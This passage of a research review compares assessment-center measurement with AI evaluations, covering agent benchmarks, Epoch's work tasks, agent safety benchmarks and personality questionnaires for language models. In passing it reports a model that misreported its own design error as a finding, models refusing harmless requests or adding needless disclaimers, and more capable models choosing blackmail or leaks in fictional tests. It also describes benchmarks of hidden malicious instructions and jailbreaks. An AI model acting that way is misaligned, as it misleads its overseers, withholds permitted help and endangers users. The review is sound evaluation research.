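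The ratings largely followed the scripts. Experts who checked the videos had found the fourth candidate less inconsistent than intended, which may explain the low figure of 9%. Experience also affected the ratings. The first candidate performed the same in both exercises, yet the exercise accounted for 16% of the variance in the students' ratings, compared with no more than 2% in the psychologists' or managers' ratings. Trained observers can therefore tell dimensions apart when the behaviour differs clearly enough. The experiment had only one actor for each pattern and cannot show which pattern real candidates follow.

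In *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, Lance (2008) argued that candidates mostly behave differently from one exercise to another, and that assessors record this fairly accurately. Someone may be persuasive with one worried subordinate but ineffective in a group of five rivals. In this view, the exercise effect is useful information about how a person handles a particular task. Earlier work by Lance and others supports this, because the exercise factor correlated with outside measures such as cognitive ability tests, which would not be expected if it reflected rating errors. Lance proposed redesigning centers around tasks or roles rather than dimensions.

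Almost all the experts who published replies disagreed. Arthur, Day and Woehr blamed poor measurement. They said centers often use vague, overlapping dimensions and rate each with a single item, and few employers check whether their dimensions can be told apart before using them. Woehr and Arthur's 2003 meta-analysis had found that ratings of the same dimension correlated at .43 when assessors rated it after all the exercises, compared with .29 when they rated it after each one. Training assessors raised the correlation from .29 to .36. The first comparison has a weakness, however, because assessors who wait until the end can form one opinion of a person's planning and apply it to everything they remember.

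Better design has not removed the exercise effect. The promotion center gave its assessors 32 hours of training, scales with several examples of behaviour for each rating, and dimensions close to those Arthur and colleagues recommend, but its ratings still followed the exercises.

### Splitting a rating into its sources

Factor models usually work with one rating for each dimension in each exercise, so they cannot separate what assessors agree on from what only one of them believes. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and others developed in the 1960s and 1970s, makes this separation possible when several assessors rate the same performance. It treats a rating as a sum:

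rating = average + person + person × dimension + person × exercise + person × dimension × exercise + assessor effects and error

The person term is high for someone who does well at everything. The person × dimension term reflects the stable trait that the label names, such as being better at planning than at other things in every exercise. The person × exercise term reflects doing better in one exercise, such as the group discussion, than in others on every dimension. The three-way term covers more specific cases, such as planning unusually well in the discussion but not in the role-play. The method estimates the variance of each term across candidates, and these variances add up to the total variance.

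| Source of differences between candidates | Single rating | Dimension score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 17% | 34% | 51% |
| Person × dimension | 1% | 2% | under 1% |
| Person × exercise | 35% | 23% | 35% |
| Person × dimension × exercise | 23% | 15% | 3% |
| Assessor effects and error | 23% | 26% | 11% |

*Putka and Hoffman's estimates for one assessor. A dimension score averages three exercises, and the overall score averages eight dimensions in three exercises.*

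The shares change because averaging shrinks some sources of variance and not others. Averaging over three exercises divides the variance from every exercise-related source by three but leaves the person term unchanged. Averaging over dimensions shrinks the dimension-related sources in the same way, so the stable trait accounts for almost none of the variance in the overall score.

We can also use the table to predict how well a score will hold up under new conditions, since only the sources that stay the same contribute to the correlation. If two assessors rate planning in two different exercises, only person and person × dimension stay the same. Together they account for 18%, so the expected correlation is .18. It rises to only .27 if the same assessor rates both exercises, which is further evidence that assessors cause little of the exercise effect.

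When two assessors score candidates' planning in the same three exercises, the expected correlation between their average scores is .74. It falls to .36 if the second assessor uses three new exercises. An employer who checked only whether assessors agreed would conclude that the planning score was fairly reliable, and would miss that it is a much weaker guide to planning in other situations.

### The case that centers do not measure competencies

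Dewberry (2024) argues that this method has shown "beyond reasonable doubt" that centers do not measure stable dimensions, which employers usually call "competencies". The argument rests on four studies of centers that followed recommended practice: Putka and Hoffman's, and three by Jackson and colleagues from 2005, 2016 and 2022. Together they cover 19 runs of a center and more than 4,400 candidates.

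| Center | Person | Person × exercise | Person × dimension × exercise | Person × dimension | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, New Zealand (2005) | 32% | 34% | not estimated | 2% | 32% |
| Government, United States (2013) | 34% | 23% | 15% | 2% | 26% |
| Government, South-East Asia (2016) | 53% | 25% | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Police, United Kingdom (2022) | 36% | 36% | 2% | 1% | 25% |

*Shares of variance in dimension scores, after averaging across exercises.*

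The stable trait accounts for no more than 2% of the variance in any of the four studies, which cover different jobs and countries. Dewberry therefore considers it misleading, and possibly harmful, to tell candidates how they scored on each competency. The low estimates also weaken earlier evidence, such as that of Meriac and colleagues, that dimension ratings predict job performance, because a planning score averaged across exercises mostly reflects general and exercise performance. Dewberry co-wrote two of the four studies, but Hoffman, who has defended dimensions, co-wrote another, so the low estimates don't come only from critics of dimensions.

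Researchers disagree mainly about the three-way source. Putka and Hoffman read it as evidence that dimensions exist but take different forms in different situations. For example, influencing a group may require good arguments, while influencing a subordinate in private may require rewards and feedback. The center they studied therefore told candidates how they did on each dimension within each exercise. Others have objected that this can overwhelm people, since ten dimensions in five exercises would give fifty results.

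Dewberry suggests that the three-way source may be an artefact, because most centers do not rate every dimension in every exercise. If planning is rated only in the discussion and the in-basket, someone who does well in those two will get a high planning score without being a better planner. This is a problem for averaged scores, but it does not explain the three-way source well. Putka and Hoffman estimated that source from individual ratings before any averaging, and a strong performance that raises every rating in an exercise counts as person × exercise in their analysis. The three-way share comes from cases where both assessors saw a candidate do better on one dimension than on another within the same exercise. The UK police center also left some dimensions out of some exercises, yet its three-way share was only 2%.

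Stronger opposing evidence comes from *Exercises and Dimensions Are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (Hoffman, Melchers and colleagues, 2011), which grouped similar dimensions, such as analysis and judgement, into two to four broad ones. In four centers with between 88 and 1,075 candidates, a model with broad dimensions, exercises and a general factor fitted the ratings better than the older models did. On average, exercises accounted for 41% of the variance in ratings, the general factor for 14% and the broad dimensions for 13%.

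Part of that 13% may reflect individual assessors' opinions. When one assessor rates a candidate in several exercises, that assessor's fixed view of the candidate's leadership can appear in a factor model as a stable trait. In Putka and Hoffman's data, views that one assessor held across exercises but other assessors did not share accounted for 12% of the variance in dimension scores.

Hoffman and colleagues also compared the ratings with later success in two of the centers, which an assessor's fixed opinion would be unlikely to predict. At a utility company, exercises explained almost none of the variance in salary growth over four years, and broad dimensions explained a further 6%. At a drinks company, exercises explained 3% to 5% of the variance in three measures of managers' performance ratings, and broad dimensions added 2% to 8%. The general factor had no significant effect at either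 company.

These gains are modest, and some details are hard to explain. The utility company had only 88 candidates, and the researchers dropped interpersonal skills from that analysis because they correlated at −.85 with leadership. At the drinks company, communication accounted for most of the gain, and candidates with better interpersonal skills scored lower on one of the three performance measures. A few broad dimensions may add to a forecast, but the evidence does not seem to support a profile of eight or ten separate traits.

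The special issue that included Dewberry's article did not settle the dispute. In it, Nottingham and Rupp proposed that centers rate inclusive leadership as a new dimension, but their paper is conceptual and has no new estimate of how much variance dimensions explain. Ingold and colleagues compared short clips from the start, middle and end of three exercises, and found that candidates made similar impressions throughout. These impressions predicted ratings in the center and could also be related to job performance. This fits a large person term, but does not show whether candidates were consistently competent or just made a consistently good impression.

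### Forecasting a job without measuring the trait

A center can still predict job performance, because a forecast needs only a score that shares something with the later behaviour, whatever its label. If the sources of a score are unrelated to one another, its validity is the sum of their separate contributions:

validity = sum over sources of √(share of variance) × (correlation of that source with the criterion)

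In the promotion center, the person accounted for 51% of the variance in overall scores, and the person × exercise interaction accounted for 35%. Suppose, for illustration, that the person part correlates .30 with performance in a supervisor's job, because generally capable people do well there too, and that the interaction correlates .15, because the exercises copy some of the job's tasks. The person part then adds √.51 × .30, or about .21, to the overall score's correlation with job performance, and the interaction adds √.35 × .15, or about .09, for a total validity of about .30. The stable trait, at 0.4% of the variance, would add only about .02 even if it correlated .30 with performance.

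By the same arithmetic, a forecast's validity falls to about .21 for a new job that contains none of the tasks in the exercises, because the exercise part then contributes nothing. It falls further if the new job depends less on whatever makes people do well in general. Lance and colleagues speculate that this consists of cognitive ability, conscientiousness and experience, in which case cheaper tests would capture much of it. If a trait score for "planning" contains almost no stable planning, the employer has no reason to expect a high scorer to plan well in another job.

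How much predictive accuracy an assessment center loses when the job changes depends on which part of its scores predicts performance, and the evidence on this conflicts. Dewberry attributes the prediction to both general and exercise performance. Hoffman and colleagues found that only exercises and broad dimensions had any predictive value in the two companies they followed. Two earlier studies by Lance and others found strong support for exercises but at best modest support for the general factor. If most of the predictive power comes from exercises, an employer should expect a larger loss of accuracy in a new job.

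Even two exercises of the same type can differ in how well they predict performance. The drinks company's center included two leaderless group discussions. Scores in one correlated significantly with all three performance measures, at .15 to .18. Scores in the other correlated at .08 to .14, none of them significantly. The difference could be chance, but the two discussions correlated at only .35 with each other, so sharing a format did not ensure that they measured the same thing.

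### Designing exercises and reporting scores

The most direct way to reduce the exercise effect is to use more exercises. Putka and Hoffman's components imply that an overall score from one exercise would correlate about .28 with another assessor's score from a different exercise. If each score came from three exercises, the correlation would rise to .51, and with six it would be .65. These figures assume eight dimensions and new exercises that differ from the old ones about as much as the old ones differed among themselves. An employer who used six versions of the same discussion would measure performance in that discussion more reliably, but could not expect the score to predict performance in other work as well as a score from six varied exercises would.

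Adding exercises also helps more than adding assessors. When one assessor rates one dimension in one exercise, the expected correlation with ratings from a new exercise and new assessors is .18. A second assessor raises it to about .21, and a second exercise to about .29. A second assessor still protects the candidate against one person's mistake, but doesn't show how the candidate behaves in a different situation.

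Employers should report scores by exercise, since exercises account for so much of what assessors agree on. "Handled the budget dispute well but let others set the agenda in the group discussion" is closer to the evidence than "strong planner, weak influence". Lance and colleagues describe one way to do this, which Lowry developed in the 1990s. Designers choose the most important tasks in a job, build exercises that copy them and give assessors a checklist of the actions each task requires. But in 2004 there was little evidence on whether such centers are more reliable or predict better. The choice of tasks also matters more in these centers, because the scores are no longer meant to apply to tasks that were left out.

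If an employer still wants dimensions, a few broad ones have better support than many narrow ones. Each should appear in several exercises, preferably all of them, so that its average doesn't depend on which exercises included it. At least two assessors should rate each performance independently. The employer can then estimate the person × dimension share to check whether the ratings reflect a dimension before reporting anyone's score on it.

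An employer cannot justify a claim about a trait from one exercise, because the score mixes person, dimension and exercise effects, and no analysis can separate them. A developer who runs one group scenario and labels the result "cooperativeness" has the same problem, no matter how many times they repeat the scenario.

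## What static benchmarks predict about AI agents at work

The better static benchmarks already predict deployment behaviour, the less a group evaluation can add. Static benchmark scores predict results on other ability tests quite well, including tests that cost a hundred times as much to run. They are less good at predicting whether an agent's work would satisfy an employer, and scores on one safety benchmark often don't predict scores even on other safety benchmarks.

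### Predicting agent benchmarks from short questions

Agent benchmarks are expensive because each task can take many steps in a working computer environment. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) report a cost of $1.19 per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. The full set would cost about $600, while most short benchmark questions cost a cent or less each. The researchers therefore tried to predict models' scores on four agent benchmarks from 100 short questions.

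PACE draws its questions from 19 existing benchmarks with nearly 60,000 items in total. It chooses a separate set of 100 for each agent benchmark, using the scores of models already tested on both kinds of benchmark. It rates an item as relevant if the models' order on that item matches their order on the agent benchmark, or reverses it. It also measures how much each item contributes to the main patterns in the table of scores. PACE picks some of the 100 items for relevance alone and the rest for the highest product of relevance and contribution. For each group, a regression uses a new model's answers to forecast its score on the agent benchmark, and PACE takes a weighted average of the two forecasts.

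Song and colleagues tested the method on 14 models. To predict each model's score, they chose the items and fitted the regressions using only the other 13. Excluding the predicted model matters because, with so many items and so few models, results on some items will match agent benchmark scores by chance.

| Agent benchmark | Task | Average error, in points | Rank correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
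|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.8 | .79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported software bugs | 2.1 | .67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs when reports include images | 2.2 | .89 | 85% |
| SWT-bench | Write tests that expose reported bugs | 5.1 | .89 | 90% |

PACE puts about one pair of models in six in the wrong order on average, which is accurate enough to decide which models to test in full. It is less useful for choosing among the best of them, as the results for SWE-bench Verified show. Its errors there are the smallest of the four benchmarks, but its ranking is the worst. This would happen if the models' scores were close together, because a forecast near the average would then have only a small error, but even a small error can change the order.

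The sample also has only 14 models, so a rank correlation of .67 has a 95% interval of roughly .2 to .9. The result depends on the analysis too. Each agent benchmark has at most 500 tasks, so Song and colleagues fitted the regressions to many randomly resampled versions of the scores. Without that step, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified drops to .39.

At equal accuracy, PACE costs about a hundredth as much as running a random sample of the agent benchmark's own tasks. A plain average of the 19 benchmarks would be a stronger baseline than the random sample, since a simple average predicted scores on work-like tasks well in Zhu's data.

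The chosen items can have little to do with the job. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 items chosen to predict it test visual understanding, including visual puzzles and questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these items best distinguish between the strongest models, most of which can already do the coding items. As with assessment centers, a score can predict performance without measuring the expected skill. Such a forecast is fragile, because a developer who trained a model on visual puzzles might raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing software.

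Song and colleagues warn that PACE's errors may grow for a model with a new architecture or training method, and they advise updating the set of reference models regularly. They also ran all four agent benchmarks with the same scaffold, whereas companies build their own. The largest limit is that PACE predicts how well an agent does alone on another benchmark, which leaves open whether that benchmark predicts anything about the agent's behaviour at work.

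### From public tasks to hidden ones

Rankings can change even within one contest. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* discusses a competition in which 149 teams' agents handled industrial equipment maintenance. The organisers ranked entries on a public leaderboard and again in a hidden evaluation. The correlation between the two rankings was .69 across 20 teams on the planning track and −.13 across 13 teams on the execution track.

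The 95% interval for execution runs from about −.64 to .45, so the public ranks may have been useless or moderately useful for predicting the hidden ones. The paper calls this result only suggestive. The planning result is firmer, although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones and the 20 teams had only eight different public scores. Both correlations leave out most of the 149 teams. If mainly the stronger teams entered the hidden evaluation, the narrower range of scores would have lowered both correlations.

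Other comparisons of agent benchmarks vary just as widely. The paper cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which the rank correlations ranged from .32 to .85. It also describes a difference between two agent designs that a benchmark of single requests would miss. Their scores on single requests were similar, but over the second to fifth requests in a conversation, one took 4.2 times as long as the other because only the faster one made good use of its earlier work.

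The paper's remedy is to judge leaderboards by how well their rankings hold up on other tasks. It proposes three tests.

| Test | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | The sample of tasks | Rank agents on a random part of the benchmark, then on the rest |
| Cross-subset transfer | The type of equipment or problem | Rank agents on chillers, then on hydraulic pumps |
| Adversarial perturbation | The wording, but not the problem | Rename a machine, rephrase a date range or add irrelevant details |

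According to the paper, failing the held-out test is strong negative evidence, but passing it shows little. Cross-subset transfer is the most realistic test, because a company may well use an agent on machines the benchmark left out.

A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it cannot rank a single agent. The paper therefore also proposes a score for each agent, which starts from its average result. It then subtracts one penalty if the agent's rank shifts between the tests and another if its results are uneven across tasks. The weights are still open, because this is a position paper without new experiments. It does commit to publishing its position as refuted if a controlled study fails to meet these conditions:

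- In at least two of the three tests, ranks on the original tasks and the new ones correlate below .85.
- In at least 10% of random splits, agents from the top three fall out of the top five on the held-out tasks.
- Agents with higher average scores also tend to vary more on the new tasks, with a correlation above .2.
- The ten best agents by the new score and the ten best by average score have an overlap below .85.

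Stating such conditions in advance is unusual and useful, but two of them are too easy to meet. The overlap in the last condition is the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists differ by one agent, nine agents are on both and eleven are on at least one, so the overlap is .82 and the condition is met.

Noise alone could satisfy the condition on rank correlations. If repeated runs of each set of tasks correlate at only .80, the expected correlation between the two sets is also .80, even when the agents' true order is identical on both. A fair test would first measure how consistent each ranking is across repeated runs. The whole interval for the execution result is below .85, but the planning interval extends to about .85, so the contest doesn't settle whether the planning correlation is below .85.

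Hidden tasks protect against agents that fit the public items too closely, but they are still test tasks. The organisers choose the problems, tools and scoring rules, and no factory depends on the answers. An agent could keep the same rank in all three tests, and that rank could still predict little about how the agent treats a hurried manager or a colleague who gives it bad information.

### An institute's own work as the criterion

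The research institute Epoch AI came closer to measuring job performance by giving models tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and research design. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

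*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) scores each model by the share of requirements its work meets, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. They were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, with 166 for Fable and 169 for Astra. In that round, the index was a fair guide to how the two leaders compared.

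In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the newer versions of both leaders and four other models. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores on the index, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees. Leading the benchmarks therefore does not guarantee that a model meets an employer's needs.

The October round used 11 tasks, which is too few to separate closely matched models with confidence. If the difference between two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 9 points, so much of even a 15-point gap could come from the choice of tasks. There could also be a real difference between the models that tied in October. Two models are too few to calculate a useful validity coefficient.

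Benchmarks may still separate strong models from weak ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even on Epoch's well-defined tasks. On the cybersecurity version of the index, the best of them scored about as well as the top closed models from six or seven months earlier. Both comparisons support this, although neither includes a correlation. But the index may be little help in choosing between two leading models, just as an ability test is little help in choosing between candidates already screened on ability.

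One problem is that an overall index combines different skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks the index down by subject and finds that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An employer hiring an agent to write software would have done better to use the software engineering score.

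An agent's score also depends on which kinds of work are tested. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. An institute that designs charts and plans experiments needs different things from a trading firm, so a single score for "real work" can't measure how useful an agent is in every workplace, and a single benchmark can't predict it.

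Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Benchmark designers often aim to show progress over earlier models instead of comparing models with people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Epoch's tasks require more judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of the runs it was studying could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that checked only whether the code ran would have missed the mistake.

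Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work behind the 65% averages if an employee had submitted it. A model could therefore raise its average by many points without producing any more work that Epoch could use unrevised. An employer who wants finished work should count acceptable results as well as measure average quality, and a different model may do best on each measure.

Epoch's tasks also became less typical of its work as models improved. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. This keeps the test difficult, but the average then leaves out work that Epoch has begun to automate. Each model also worked alone, and the study measured the quality of its output, so the results cannot show how the same model would share the work with colleagues.

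### Safety scores and general ability

Employers also want to know whether an agent will behave safely, and many developers report a single benchmark score as evidence. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether one such score can stand in for another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge is a static benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether each is unsafe. In the other three, the model acts as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it follows malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison uses R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

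| Model | R-Judge, safe records recognised | InjecAgent, attacks resisted | AgentHarm, safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | .04 | .32 | .89 |
| o3-mini | .97 | .87 | .77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | .79 | .94 | .42 |
| Mistral-Large | .50 | .81 | .24 |

*Four of the 18 models that completed all three benchmarks. Higher is safer or more accurate.*

Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models, but it recognises the fewest safe records and resists few attacks. A weak model could score best because the AgentHarm score is one minus the share of a harmful task that the agent completes, and it does not count refusals separately. An agent that tries to do harm but lacks the skill can therefore score as well as one that refuses.

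Wang and colleagues did not expect the benchmarks to agree, since they measure different behaviour. But a developer's choice of model could depend on which benchmark they used. The size of the disagreement is hard to estimate from a few models. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the recognition of safe records was −.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but .02 across 18. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least .5, positive or negative.

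#### A constant answer that beats real models

R-Judge's main score has a more basic fault. The score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answered "unsafe" every time would have a recall of 1, because it would catch every unsafe record, and a precision of .527, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × .527 / 1.527, or .690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored below this, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labelled 97% of the safe records but scored only .702.

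Balanced accuracy avoids the problem by averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records, so an agent that always gives the same answer scores .50. Checks like this are easy to run and also apply to group evaluations. If most of the colleagues in a scenario give good advice, an agent that always agrees may appear excellent at judging whom to trust.

#### What safety scores add to knowledge tests

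Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA. For R-Judge, the correlation depended on the scoring method. F1 correlated .76 with MMLU and .62 with GPQA, while the share of safe records recognised correlated only .16 and .07. F1 therefore partly reflects how much a model knows, whereas the other score, calculated from the same answers, is nearly independent of that.

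A combined score from the two knowledge tests correlated .60 with success on τ²-Bench customer service tasks. After the researchers controlled for this score, none of the three safety scores had a detectable relation to success. With about 20 models, the researchers could reliably detect only correlations above roughly .62, so smaller but useful relations remain possible. Safety tests are also not mainly meant to predict success at customer service.

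But models with higher knowledge scores tended to make less safe choices in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −.44 across 21 models. If this held in deployment, developers who shortlisted models by benchmark score would tend to choose less safe ones. The scenarios are fictional and the analysis is exploratory, so the result does not estimate how models behave at work, but it is a reason to measure such conduct directly.

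The strongest correlation between a safety score and an outside measure was .72, between AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. This figure controls for knowledge, and its interval is wide, from .17 to .97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation shows only that two similar tests agree.

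An earlier comparison found no more agreement. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks, three of which Wang and colleagues also used. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models identically. For m rankings without ties, W converts to an average correlation between pairs of tests:

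average rank correlation = (m·W − 1) / (m − 1)

W was .10, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −.20. Unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time. These results are not evidence that the tests agree, though 12 models are too few to establish that the tests conflict.

Li and colleagues also catalogued 40 benchmarks of agents' safety and found that most use restricted, artificial environments. The benchmarks test attacks and harmful requests from outside more often than problems that arise within the agent. For example, when a long conversation outgrows what a model can read at once, software may summarise the earlier part and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting", which a test of only a few steps will not reveal. Li and colleagues also argue that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or the spread of errors among agents.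 That may be right, but their comparison of 12 models covered other risks and did not test this claim.

### Where a group evaluation could add most

The case for group evaluations is weakest when the goal is to predict results on another test of ability. PACE's forecasts had an average correlation of .74 with agents' benchmark scores, at a tiny fraction of the cost of running the benchmarks. For work like Epoch's, static scores seem useful for ruling out weak models, but there is too little evidence to tell how well they distinguish between the best ones. For safe conduct, the choice of benchmark can change which model looks best, and more capable models may behave less safely.

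None of these studies compares benchmark scores with a record of what agents did after release, or measures what an agent adds to a team, which its solo scores may or may not predict. Replaying real conversations with a new model bases the forecast on conditions closer to deployment, but it is not a static benchmark. For the purchasing team, a study would need to test whether models' benchmark scores correlate with, for example, how often each model reported its own errors to the manager over several months.

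Under the formula for incremental validity, the amount a group evaluation adds to a benchmark's predictions depends heavily on that unknown correlation. Suppose the group evaluation has a validity of .40 and correlates .30 with the benchmark. If the benchmark's validity is .74, the group evaluation adds about .035 to the explained variance. If the benchmark's validity for reporting errors is only .10, the group evaluation adds about .15, more than four times as much.

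## What questionnaires predict about language models

Safety benchmarks give conflicting results about which models behave best. An easier method is to have models describe themselves, and researchers have done this with the kind of personality questionnaire that employers use, usually the 44-item Big Five Inventory. A prompt tells the model to rate each statement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly) and to return only the numbers. Researchers then average the ratings for each trait, after reversing the ratings of statements worded in the opposite direction. They repeat the questionnaire many times because answers can change with the wording of the prompt and with temperature, which controls how random the output is.

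Questionnaire answers could predict behaviour in two ways. Models that rate themselves as more cautious than other models might also act more cautiously. Or a single model's answers might track how its behaviour changes with its instructions or the situation. A developer choosing one of six models for the purchasing team needs answers that predict differences between models, but the strongest published correlations come from changes within a model.

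### Broad traits and behaviour

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then tested them on tasks from psychology experiments. To test risk-taking, they had each model choose how many of 32 cards to flip, knowing that some carried a penalty. To test implicit bias, they had it assign words to two social groups. For honesty, they compared its confidence with its accuracy on factual questions, and checked whether that confidence held when it saw its answer again. For sycophancy, they had it judge a moral dilemma, then showed it the dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion.

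Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in studies of people, when chance would give 50%. One large model, Qwen3-235B, did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the expected direction. A link in the opposite direction could still help forecast behaviour if it were consistent, but Han and colleagues found that the pattern varied between traits, tasks and models. Telling a model to adopt an agreeable character greatly raised its agreeableness score but had little consistent effect on how often it deferred to the user.

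*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open models on 104 everyday queries, which are closer to most models' ordinary work than card games and moral dilemmas. Each query had five possible responses, and earlier research with 681 people had linked many of these responses to values or personality traits. The researchers calculated how likely each model was to produce each response, then ranked the values and traits that its most likely responses expressed.

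Two questionnaires on the same values or traits gave similar rankings of them, with average correlations of .74 for values and .77 for personality. The correlations between questionnaires and responses were only .11 to .31. People's questionnaire answers did predict which responses they found closest to their own thinking, so the responses contain relevant information. The study scored fixed responses, not text the models wrote freely.

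Models may give consistent answers because they recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. When Song, Choi and colleagues asked models to identify the value or trait behind each item, the average F1 was between .69 and .83 for questionnaires but .09 for the everyday responses. The researchers then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious, for example by replacing "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going. After this change, the intended trait explained 24% of the variance in personality answers, down from 49%. The effect on the values questionnaire was smaller and less certain.

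### Questions written for language models

Human personality traits may be a poor way to describe models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 questions about habits that models are known for, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers grouped into five traits. Each model also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses on the same traits.

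| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .51 |

*Correlations across 25 models.*

Developers need this comparison when choosing between models, but the average correlation was only .09, with a 95% interval of −.07 to .18. The questionnaire was very consistent, with an internal reliability of at least .93 for every trait. Yet the models' answers about guardedness did not match the ratings from people and AI judges, who largely agreed on which models were cautious. Verbosity may be an exception, though its interval runs from −.18 to .70.

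The choice of judge also affected the result. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was statistically significant in a single test, but Contreras did not correct for the number of comparisons. A developer who checked the questionnaire only against AI judges could conclude that it worked.

Within a single model, questionnaire answers are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) checked whether a model that agreed more with one statement than another also acted more in line with that statement in matching situational judgment tests. The relationship was inconsistent, and for several traits it was negative.

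### Broad traits against specific intentions

Broad traits predict particular actions weakly in people as well, with correlations rarely above about .20. A person's stated intention to do a particular thing in a particular situation predicts that action better, with a correlation of about .47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared questions about broad traits with questions about specific intentions in 11 models, using versions of the same four tasks.

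The specific questions named a strategy and a task. Before the card game, a model rated its intention to avoid losses consistently over the next 20 rounds on a scale from 1 to 7. Other questions asked whether the strategy was sensible, whether others expected it and whether the model could follow it. Each task had two strategies. In the card game, for example, they were avoiding losses and seeking gains, and in the dilemmas they were using independent judgement and deferring when unsure. None of the prompts told the model to act consistently with its answers.

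The researchers tested every model under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). With two strategies, that gave about 54 observations per model and task. For each model, they correlated how strongly it endorsed a strategy with how closely its behaviour followed that strategy, then averaged the correlations across models. They put the questions and the task in one conversation for half the experiment, and in separate conversations with the same settings for the other half.

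| Task | Specific question | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude to the strategy | .67 | .53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | .47 | −.07 |
| Card game | Intention | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same conversation, the specific questions had an average correlation of .40 with behaviour across honesty, sycophancy and the card game. The best broad trait on each of those tasks reached only .06 or .07. The correlation for the specific questions varied widely between models. Across all four tasks, it was .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers tended to predict the opposite of its behaviour.

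Some of these correlations are also hard to interpret because the study used two strategies. On every task except the card game, the observations fell into two clusters, one for each strategy. The correlation on those tasks mostly reflects the difference between two prompts, and provides little evidence about whether a slightly stronger intention goes with slightly different behaviour. The researchers also correlated how much a model's answers changed between the two strategies with how much its behaviour changed, and found a correlation of .46 for the card game but −.02 for sycophancy. This check does not work for honesty, because its two strategies, reporting well-calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable, are not opposites.

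### Common cause and priming

Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model's answers might match its behaviour. One is a common cause, such as training that shapes both what a model writes about deferring to users and how often it defers. The other is priming, in which the questions and the model's answers stay in the text it reads and influence what it does next.

A model's questionnaire answers may match its later behaviour because both have a common cause, or because answering the questions primed the model. Only a common cause helps to forecast deployment, because an agent at work will not have just completed a questionnaire. Running the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations removes priming, so it is the better test of a forecast.

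#### The collapse of the sycophancy link

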